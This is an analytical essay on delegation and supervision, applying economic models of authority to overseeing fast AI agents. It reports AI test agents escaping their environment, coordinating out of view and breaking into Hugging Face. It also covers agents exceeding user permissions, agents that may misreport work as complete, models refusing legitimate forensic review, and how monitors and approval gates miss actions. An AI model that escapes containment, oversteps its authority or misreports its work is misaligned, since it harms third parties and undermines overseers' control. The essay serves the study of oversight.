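If both people study as much as before, giving the decision to the subordinate changes the outcome only when both he and his superior are informed. She loses control in those cases because she can't overrule him as she would have before. In return, he studies more because she can no longer discard what he finds, while she studies less.

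Suppose B and b are both 100, and studying costs the superior 100E² and the subordinate 62.5e². If the superior is overloaded with other work, her cost doubles to 200E². The table shows how much each would choose to study and what the superior earns.

| Situation | Formal authority | Superior informed | Subordinate informed | Superior's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α and β are 0.6 | Superior | 34% | 53% | 43.3 |
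| | Subordinate | 13% | 74% | 45.9 |
| α and β are 0.6, superior overloaded | Superior | 15% | 68% | 45.3 |
| | Subordinate | 6% | 77% | 47.0 |
| α and β are 0.3 | Superior | 43% | 45% | 32.3 |
| | Subordinate | 11% | 77% | 24.5 |

Delegation is worthwhile when the superior's and subordinate's interests overlap by 60%, because the subordinate's extra effort outweighs the superior's loss of control. When they overlap by only 30%, the superior should keep authority.

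Overloading a superior shifts real authority to her subordinate even if she keeps formal authority. She approves his proposal in 35% of cases in the first row and in 58% when she is overloaded. She also earns more in this example, because he studies harder when he expects less interference. Aghion and Tirole showed that the best number of subordinates in their model always leaves the superior overloaded, because a superior with time to spare could not credibly promise to leave her subordinates alone.

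#### How urgency leads to approval

A deadline has a similar effect if the superior can start investigating only when the proposal arrives. Suppose the proposed product earns 60% of the best product's daily profit, and each day of investigation has a 10% chance of revealing the best one. Waiting a day gives up that 60% for the day, but has a 10% chance of gaining the other 40% on every remaining day. Waiting is worthwhile only if the product has more than 15 days left on the market. With 30 days left, the superior should investigate for at most 15. With 10 days left, she should approve the proposal at once, however broad her formal authority is.

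The superior could start her own investigation before the subordinate's proposal arrives, but she would waste some of that work when he finds nothing worth proposing. Aghion and Tirole mention thesis examiners who wait for the finished document and then have little choice but to accept it.

#### When the subordinate keeps information back

The subordinate may also have early information that would make the superior's study easier. If she has formal authority, he gains from sharing it only when β is greater than e, because he gets βb if she becomes informed and b with probability e if she does not.

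In the first row of the table, β is 0.6 and e is 0.53, so the subordinate would share what he knows. When the superior is overloaded, e rises to 0.68 and he would keep it to himself, so she doesn't get his help when she most needs it. In this model, a subordinate with formal authority has no such reason to stay silent, because his superior can't use the information to overrule him.

### Delegating the decision or asking for a report

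Suppose now that the subordinate already knows the facts, so the superior doesn't have to encourage him to find out. She can let him decide, or ask him for a report and decide herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) compares these options. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000) works out a simple form of the usual illustration for an investor and a financial adviser.

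Suppose headquarters must set a branch's budget. The right amount x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 million dollars, and only the branch manager knows it. If headquarters sets the budget at a, its loss is (a − x)². The manager always wants 0.1 million dollars more than the right amount.

If headquarters delegates, he spends x + 0.1 every time, so the loss is 0.1² = 0.010. If it ignores him and always spends 0.5, the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

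A report falls between the two. If headquarters took his figure literally, he would add 0.1 to it. If headquarters then subtracted 0.1, he would add more. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium such a sender reports only which range the truth lies in. Here, the most he can credibly report is whether the true figure is below or above 0.3. Headquarters responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65.

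At x = 0.3 the manager wants 0.4, which is exactly halfway between those two budgets, so he has no reason to lie in either direction. Below 0.3 he prefers 0.15, and above it he prefers 0.65. The upper range has to be wide, because otherwise a manager with a small need would gain by claiming a large one. The average loss is

0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12 ≈ 0.031

The loss when headquarters sets the budget is three times the loss from delegation. Headquarters corrects for the manager's bias, but it no longer knows whether the right budget is 0.4 or 0.9.

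The table gives the losses for other biases. In the last column, the manager can choose any budget up to 1 minus his bias, which is the best cap in this example.

| Manager's bias | Decide on his report | Delegate | Delegate with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

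When the bias is 0.25 or more, the report contains no information. Delegating is still better than deciding without information until the bias reaches about 0.29.

Delay further weakens the case for letting headquarters decide. Suppose the right budget shifts unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the report goes up and the decision comes back. This adds 0.1² to the loss from deciding on the report, bringing it to about 0.041. Even with a perfectly honest report, headquarters would lose 0.010, the same as if it let the biased manager decide.

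#### When asking is better

Dessein's result is more general than this example, but it requires the superior to know the subordinate's bias and the bias to be small compared with her uncertainty. It also takes the subordinate's knowledge as given. In *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov (2011) instead let the expert gather information by running costly trials, each of which succeeds with probability x. They found that asking for a report was best when the bias was low, and that delegation was best only in a fairly narrow middle range. When the bias was high, the superior did better by doing her own research.

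One reason is that a poorly informed expert finds it harder to exaggerate slightly. After three trials, the expert's estimate of x can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. An expert with a bias of 0.1 whose estimate is 0.4 would like the decision to be 0.5, but reporting the next higher estimate would make it 0.6, which is no better for the expert than 0.4. The superior can therefore get an honest report. Her expected loss is 0.033, compared with 0.043 if she delegates to the same expert, because delegation adds the bias without adding any information.

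The superior can also threaten to ignore an expert who has done too little research. In some of Argenziano and colleagues' calculations, this threat made the expert learn more than was best for the two of them together. Their paper is a preliminary draft and relies on computed cases, but it gives a reason to doubt that delegation is best whenever the subordinate knows more.

#### What people do in experiments

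In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) tested the choice in a laboratory. A manager had to pick project A, B or C, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager earned 120 from A, 80 from B and 10 from C, while the worker earned 10, 80 and 120.

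The manager could ask the worker for a message or let the worker choose, perhaps from a shorter list. If the conflict situation occurs 40% of the time, a selfish worker with a free choice earns the manager 60 on average. Removing C raises this to 70, because the worker then settles for B in a conflict. Allowing only A gives 64.

Managers who delegated shortened the list more when conflict was more likely. But managers often kept authority, and their rate of delegation did not rise or fall consistently with how well interests matched. Keeping authority worked better than the simplest equilibrium predicts, because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their messages when interests conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a few trusting managers may explain part of this, because if some managers believe what they read, even a selfish worker gains from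 keeping messages meaningful.

### When decisions have to fit together

One manager's choice often affects another's, which seems to call for a central decision. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) examines a firm with two divisions. Each manager knows the local conditions and cares more about his own division than about the whole firm. Each division's decision should suit its local conditions without straying too far from the other division's decision.

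Headquarters can weigh both divisions' interests, but the more it cares about coordination, the more each manager gains by exaggerating. Suppose one division's ideal part is 10 centimetres long and the other's is 4. Headquarters minimises the sum of the squared gaps from these ideals plus ten times the squared difference between the two parts. If both managers report honestly, it chooses 7.1 and 6.9 centimetres. If the first manager claims to need 16, it chooses 10.3 and 9.7, which brings his part close to his ideal of 10. If the parts did not have to match, the same lie would get him a 16-centimetre part, 6 centimetres longer than his ideal.

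When the managers decide for themselves, a greater need to coordinate instead improves communication between them. Both lose if their choices clash, so each is more willing to listen and has less to gain from exaggeration. In this model, managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but the gap shrinks and eventually vanishes as coordination becomes more important.

Alonso and colleagues concluded that local authority can be better even when coordination matters a lot, provided the managers' interests are close enough. Centralisation is better when managers care mainly about their own divisions and the divisions' decisions also have to match. Large differences in division size can also reverse the result, making centralisation better.

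Their historical example is General Motors. In 1923 its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas, but left the division managers in charge. GM's success fits the theory, though we can't tell from one company's history how it would have done under central control.

The superior can also share authority over related decisions. In *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009), giving a subordinate control over one of two activities can make his reports about the other more informative if the activities are complements. The superior may then gain more from the better information than she loses by giving up some control. If the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes his reports less informative.

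### AI agents that write what their supervisor reads

An AI agent that selects or summarises what its supervisor reads has some real authority, even if it has no right to decide anything. Suppose an agent at the invented bank reads 1,000 fraud alerts a day and passes 20 to an investigator. The investigator can overrule the agent on any of those 20, but in practice the agent has settled the other 980. Similarly, a manager who oversees 50 agents through one agent's summary knows only what that agent reports, so her information can be narrower than it appears.

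In the economic models, the bias b could be a steady gap between what the agent's training rewarded and what the supervisor wants, even if the agent has no ambitions of its own. For example, an agent rewarded for tasks marked as complete might describe doubtful work as finished.

The argument about effort applies less well to AI agents. A human subordinate may stop looking for good projects if his boss keeps overruling him, but a developer can set how long an AI agent must search. In that case, the reason to delegate to the agent has to be its speed or the information it has.

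Supervisors who trust the agent also affect those who don't. Ottaviani considered an adviser who can't tell which clients will take advice literally and which will correct for the bias in it. If half of them are trusting and the adviser's bias is 0.1, the adviser can overstate every figure by 0.2. The sceptical clients subtract 0.2 and learn the truth, while the trusting ones lose 0.04 on average, four times as much as if all clients were trusting. In a company whose staff read the same agent's reports, a few careful readers may therefore see no problem while their colleagues are badly misled. The sceptics can correct the figures only if they know the size and direction of the bias, which may be hard to establish for a new AI system.

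The purchasing agents in Wang and colleagues' tests and the robot teams in *DynaHMRC* had no reason to mislead anyone, so those tests don't show how accurate an agent's reports would be when interests conflict.

The laboratory workers were people, but their case is still a warning here. If conflicts arise in 10% of cases and an agent distorts its reports only in those cases, 90% of its reports will be accurate. A supervisor who checks routine work and finds it correct could easily conclude that the agent is honest.

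### Agents made up of other agents

The models so far treat each layer as a single decision-maker with fixed interests. But a division consists of people who disagree, and a team of AI agents may behave in ways that none of its members aims for. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), argues that the field lacks a mathematical theory of such cases, which he calls *hierarchical agency*.

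Kulveit counts a group as an agent when describing it in terms of goals and beliefs helps to predict what it does. A company can pass this test, and so can each of its employees. He wants a theory that represents both with the same kind of mathematical object, lets them hold different beliefs, and allows each level to have goals about the other. For instance, a company may want its employees to be more loyal.

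Existing theories meet only some of these conditions. Game theory usually puts all the players on one level. The economics of designing rules and incentives treats rules as a different kind of thing from the people who follow them. Kulveit sees more promise in *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that describes perception and action at every level in terms of beliefs.

He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers had useful knowledge but no common mathematics. A theory of this kind might describe how an AI system resolves a conflict between a part that tries to be helpful and a part that tries to avoid harm, and define what it means for the whole to treat its parts fairly rather than suppress some of them.

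Kulveit has set out what the theory should do but has not developed it. One reviewer agreed that multi-agent systems are important but was not convinced that hierarchy was the right way to think about them. If a person can be treated as a single agent, an AI system may not need a theory of the person's inner parts. The reviewer also thought researchers might first have to develop the theory of single agents further.

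The same reviewer offered a test for when a group has a purpose. A choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best option. Flipping a fair coin between two outcomes fails the test, because the flip can never be better than both outcomes. Two agents can each make choices that pass the test while their combined behaviour fails it. The test partly answers Kulveit's question of when a collection of agents acts as one, though the reviewer called the model extremely simplistic.

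Another researcher objected to the word "hierarchical" because it also fits a theory of three layers with three different jobs, which does not describe groups within groups by the same rules at every scale. He preferred the word "coalitions", since coalitions divide naturally into smaller coalitions. This matters for assigning authority because a theory of coalitions need not give the larger group any right to overrule its members.

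### Checking without taking over

A higher layer can reduce its dependence on a lower one by getting some information independently. The bank's investigator could read a few original payment records each day, or have a second agent summarise the same alerts. If each agent misses a serious case 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 1% of the time. Two copies of one model would probably miss many of the same cases, so the gain would be smaller. The two agents can work at the same time, but when they disagree, the decision has to wait until someone settles the disagreement.

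Audits can take place after the lower layer has acted, so they need not slow its response. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, in which the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can stop the project later at some cost. If undoing a purchase costs $300, the superior should reverse it only when the mistake would cost more than that. Smaller mistakes are left uncorrected, and larger ones continue to do harm until the superior finds them. By then it may be impossible to recover some losses, such as a payment to a thief.

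The time an audit takes depends on where the auditor looks. If an agent misreports 2% of its tasks, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one false report. At five minutes a check, the sample takes more than eight hours. Suppose half of the false reports fall within the tenth of tasks where the auditor knows the agent's rewards differ from the bank's interests. Checking 20 of those tasks gives an 88% chance of finding a false report in under two hours.

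Limits on discretion add almost no delay when a decision is made, because the superior spends the time beforehand, when setting the limit. In the budget example, the cap of 0.9 cuts the loss from 0.0100 to 0.0087, and it helps more when the bias is larger. The superior has to know which way the subordinate leans, because a maximum budget does not correct a manager who spends too little.

Dessein found that keeping a veto over the subordinate's choice usually leaves the superior worse off than delegating without one, unless their interests conflict severely. A likely reason is that the subordinate chooses proposals that will survive the veto, and these reveal less of what the subordinate knows. The sailor who can halt a flight deck differs from this superior because he sees the danger himself and does not rely on the pilot's report.

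Dessein also identified cases where the superior should give authority to an intermediary whose interests lie between hers and the subordinate's. If the branch manager's bias is 0.3, headquarters loses 0.090 by delegating to him and 0.083 by deciding alone. If a regional manager with a bias of 0.15 decided, the branch manager would give a more informative report, and the loss would fall to 0.066. Capping the branch manager's budget instead would reduce the loss to 0.054 and avoid the wait for a report.

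## Human supervision of AI systems that act faster than people

The investigator at the invented bank can check an agent by reading a few original payment records each day. How much harm this prevents depends on what the agent does after making a mistake and before the investigator finds it. A supervisor can instead approve every action before it happens, or watch the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong, and each form of supervision sets a different deadline for the person.

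### Approving, watching and reviewing

People who work on automation often call the first two forms in this table a *human in the loop* and a *human on the loop*.

| Form of supervision | While the person decides | The person has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The action waits | Before the wait costs more than the check saves |
| Watching with the power to stop | The system carries on | Before the harm becomes unacceptable |
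| Reviewing afterwards | The action has already taken effect | Before the harm becomes permanent or the system repeats it too often |

For a person who is watching, the harm done before a stop takes effect is

harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)

Suppose an agent at the bank starts freezing the wrong accounts, two every second. If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice and 15 to decide, and the stop takes 5 seconds to work, the agent freezes 100 accounts before it stops. The bank can unfreeze them later that day, so an afternoon review might be good enough. If the agent is sending $500 payments to thieves at the same rate, the bank loses $50,000 in those 50 seconds, and an afternoon review may recover little of it.

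Approval would prevent both mistakes if the supervisor recognised them. But if each approval takes ten seconds, the supervisor can approve only 6 actions a minute, while the agent proposes 120. The agent would have to work at a twentieth of its speed. It would be slower still if it shared the supervisor with other agents, because in the model by Wang and colleagues the supervisor answers only one question at a time.

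### How reliably people approve and watch

These response times hold only if the supervisor is paying attention. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how well people sustain attention in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in steps and had to press a key whenever it made a rare jump of twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

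An automatic aid can make people less attentive. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on such an aid instead of looking for other information. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Some students also had a computer that usually, but not always, prompted them when they needed to act. When the computer gave no prompt for an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When a prompt contradicted the gauges, they followed it about 65% of the time.

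People also need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A system designed around the average driver would leave the slower ones too little time.

#### Approving the actions of AI agents

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones, though plans also give them more to disagree with.

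Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because it included commands that people should have refused. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

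The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than most users. Anthropic also ran the study to support replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. Even so, the decline over a session resembles Mackworth's result, and low stakes alone do not easily explain it, because the stakes were the same throughout.

Many users no longer approve each action. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*. In that study, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Users seem to move from approving each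 action to watching as they learn what the agent does well. The figures don't measure how often they interrupted at the right moment.

#### Learning from results that arrive late

Reviewing results afterwards removes the time pressure, but the reviewer still has to work out which decision caused the result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval strategy game. Each player commanded five aircraft and had two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Once a minute, the advisers recommended how many aircraft to send, and the player had 30 seconds to decide while the game continued. A game lasted up to seven minutes.

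Players changed their approach more after bad results than after good ones, but after a loss many delayed their attack and left their defence unchanged. The timing of the defence had a larger effect on the score, and sending defenders late and gradually worked best. A commander who changes only the timing of the attack after every failure could keep following the worse adviser's recommendations.

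The study had only 26 participants, all video-game players rather than officers. Parakh and Feigh inferred what players blamed from what the players changed. They did not run a version with immediate feedback, so delay may not be the only cause. Players had at most 14 recommendations to look back on, far fewer than an AI agent's supervisor would usually face.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

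In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents in a test, and the on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
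| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have compromised an internal service and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A third alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
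| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely source |

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, of which about 700 took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. That is almost ten a minute, too many for one person to read as they appeared.

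#### Who knew, and who could act

During the intrusion, one company had the information and another had the power to stop the agents. Hugging Face could observe the attack but could only shut the agents out of its own systems. It did so two days after detecting them, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI could have switched the agents off but did not know what they were doing. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

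On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI had some relevant information and the authority to act. The on-call staff had traced the activity to a particular test and knew that its agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. In late May, an internal team had also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. But in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had still not grasped the significance of the message exchanges. At that stage, someone needed to recognise that the activity was serious and have a clear duty to stop the test, but nobody needed to act faster than the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

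By 19 July, speed did matter, because agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems in the five and a half hours between the third alert and the first steps to stop the tests. All three alerts came on weekends, and the intrusion also began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

#### Reviewing the agents' work

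Hugging Face also relied on AI models for the review afterwards, using them to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. The filters could block requests quickly but lacked the information to judge which ones to block, and this delayed the investigation.

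Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They investigated the agents' conduct, not OpenAI's response, and did not check OpenAI's report, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the three alerts.

### Automatic monitors with people behind them

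Developers now put an automatic check between an AI agent and its human supervisor. In August 2026 Anthropic made such a check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the check sorts the agent's actions.

The agent can read files and edit files inside the project without a check, because these actions change nothing or are easy to undo. A separate AI model checks other actions, such as running a command or sending data elsewhere, unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule. That model first gives a quick yes or no. If the answer is no, it checks the action again more carefully. If the answer is still no, it blocks the action and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person decides.

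The checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations of those commands. An agent that writes what its supervisor reads has some authority over the supervisor's decision, and this design removes most of it. Anthropic also found that the model checked less well when it could read the explanations.

#### Error rates

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

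| Version of the check | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer, then careful review | 0.4% | 17% |

The careful review cuts false alarms to about a twentieth but lets more unwanted actions through. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which its user would not want. The full check would stop about 8 of the 10 and wrongly block about 40 others, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. If every block went straight to a person, that person might soon learn to dismiss them. Having the agent look for another way first avoids this.

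The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, an instruction to clean up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier versions.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test, used tasks that were deliberately unclear about how much the user had authorised. Its miss rate was much higher than the one Anthropic had found, partly because the agent could do harm by editing files, which the check does not cover. The tasks were harder than ordinary work, so the result is evidence of a risk when instructions are unclear, not an estimate of the average miss rate.

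In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%. If the testers and the check had made mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to catch.

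In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI model graded the sessions and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

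#### Delays

OpenAI's monitors read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. After the intrusion, the company extended them to the training and testing of its most capable models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

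Those targets add up to an hour. In July, the agents first reached the public internet just over three days before their first confirmed access to Hugging Face's internal data, so a one-hour response to the first event would have been fast enough. But 26 minutes after that access, agents were sharing working passwords and keys for Hugging Face's systems, and a one-hour response would have been too slow to prevent this if the monitors had missed the preparations.

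OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, but it made this claim about its own system after it knew what to look for. The 30-minute figures are goals rather than measured times. A page also does not stop a test by itself, and the staff who received the alert on 27 June investigated it and let the test continue.

The company is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. When a user of Electric Elves did not answer in time, the assistant acted on its own decision, which led to several of its worst mistakes. Stopping is a better response to silence when a pause does little harm, as with most tests, but it would be a worse one for an agent that helps run a power grid.

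### What the rules require

Two well-known sets of rules on human supervision cover quite different systems, and neither specifies in seconds or minutes how quickly a person must be able to respond.

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems classed as high-risk under the law, such as those that sort job applications or assess loan applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override its output and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 14, supervisors should also remain aware of the danger of automation bias.

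For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the law goes further and generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Requiring approval first works here because the police officer or border guard can usually wait.

The stop button helps only if someone is watching and can recognise a problem before the harm is done. Article 14 requires measures that suit the risk and the system's autonomy, so a provider of a very fast system could argue that it needs automatic limits as well. Awareness of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. The students in the flying experiment showed this bias even though they knew that the gauges were always right and the computer could be wrong.

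These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out financial fraud detection, so Article 14 would not cover the invented bank's fraud model. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Article 14 would therefore probably not have applied to the OpenAI tests that led to the July intrusion, even if its duties had already been in force.

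#### US Defense Department Directive 3000.09

The AI Act exempts military systems. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 sets the Defense Department's policy on weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets by themselves. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander need not approve each shot and can instead exercise judgment through a form of pre-authorisation, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon.

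Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before the department develops it and again before forces use it. The directive exempts systems that defend bases and vehicles with people in them against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, provided that the systems target objects such as missiles and not people. An operator must supervise these systems and be able to stop them before they cause unacceptable damage.

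A hypothetical example shows why the directive makes this exception. A ship detects a missile 12 kilometres away, which will arrive in 40 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in about 13 seconds at 900. Suppose an officer needs 10 seconds to judge the situation and the ship's defences need 5 seconds to work. If the defences wait for approval, the response takes 15 seconds, which is fast enough to stop the slower missile but not the faster one. If they start immediately, they can stop either. The officer can still watch the defences and stop them, but only if a false alarm becomes obvious within a few seconds.

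In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning from Iraq, killing both people aboard. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident report, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms, and most of their communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited what they could learn from other units.

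The Patriot crew had enough time to press a button, but they had to judge the computer largely on information it supplied. The power to stop a weapon is of limited use to a supervisor who cannot independently tell when it is wrong. The directive partly addresses this by requiring weapons to be designed to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to break it off or ask the operator for further instructions. These limits restrict the damage even if the operator notices nothing.

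### Who answers for the result

A supervisor who cannot prevent a mistake may still get the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. This protects the system's reputation and its makers. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots misunderstood the situation. Years of reliable automation had left pilots with little practice at the manual flying they suddenly had to do.

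A later case shows how hard it can be to say whether the person had control. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the car sounded an alarm only 0.2 seconds before it. A driver waiting for that alarm could not have reacted in time. But the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

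The investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors nevertheless found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had the power to stop the car, but Elish's argument still partly holds, because the job required her to watch for hours a machine that rarely needed her, and people are known to be bad at this kind of monitoring.

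It is less clear how often people blame the supervisor. Parakh and Feigh cite earlier research in which people tended to credit both the human and the AI system for good results but to blame only one of them for bad results, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI.

#### Why someone still has to be responsible

One reply to Elish is that clearing the nearest person of blame could leave nobody responsible. A machine cannot explain itself to a court or compensate a victim, and when everyone in a company shares responsibility, it may be that nobody feels obliged to press the stop button. The alert of 27 June reached people who could investigate it, but the company later concluded that it needed to define more clearly who decides to pause or end such activity.

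*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes that at least one person involved in designing or using a system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This condition meets part of both arguments. That person need not be the one at the controls. An operator who has a title and a stop button but does not understand the system would not satisfy the condition.

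#### Holding those who set the limits responsible

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make it easier to adopt faulty systems by shifting the blame to front-line staff. He proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Anthropic's experiment is the kind of test this would require, although an agency would need someone independent to run it.

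Once Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, a person in the driving seat will not be liable for offences such as speeding while an authorised car is driving itself. A company will have to take responsibility for how the car drives. The person will still have to take over when the car signals a handover, but will keep the immunity until the time allowed for taking over has run out.

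The same division could apply to the bank's agent. If it freezes two wrong accounts a second and an attentive supervisor needs 50 seconds to stop it, whoever let the agent act at that speed should answer for the first 100 accounts, not the supervisor. If the supervisor ignores a clear alarm and stops the agent only after ten minutes, the supervisor is at fault for the other 1,100. A limit of one frozen account a minute would have reduced the first 100 to about one, and only the person who set the agent's limits could have chosen it.

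Responsibility is harder to trace when many people set the limits. In the July incident, separate decisions determined what the agents could reach, which safeguards were switched off for the test, and how staff would respond to an alert. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before anyone knew its source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said the case was likely to raise questions of liability. OpenAI plans to specify which teams must help respond to such incidents and who may pause a system, isolate it or approve its return to use.

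## When AI systems have both the wider view and the faster response

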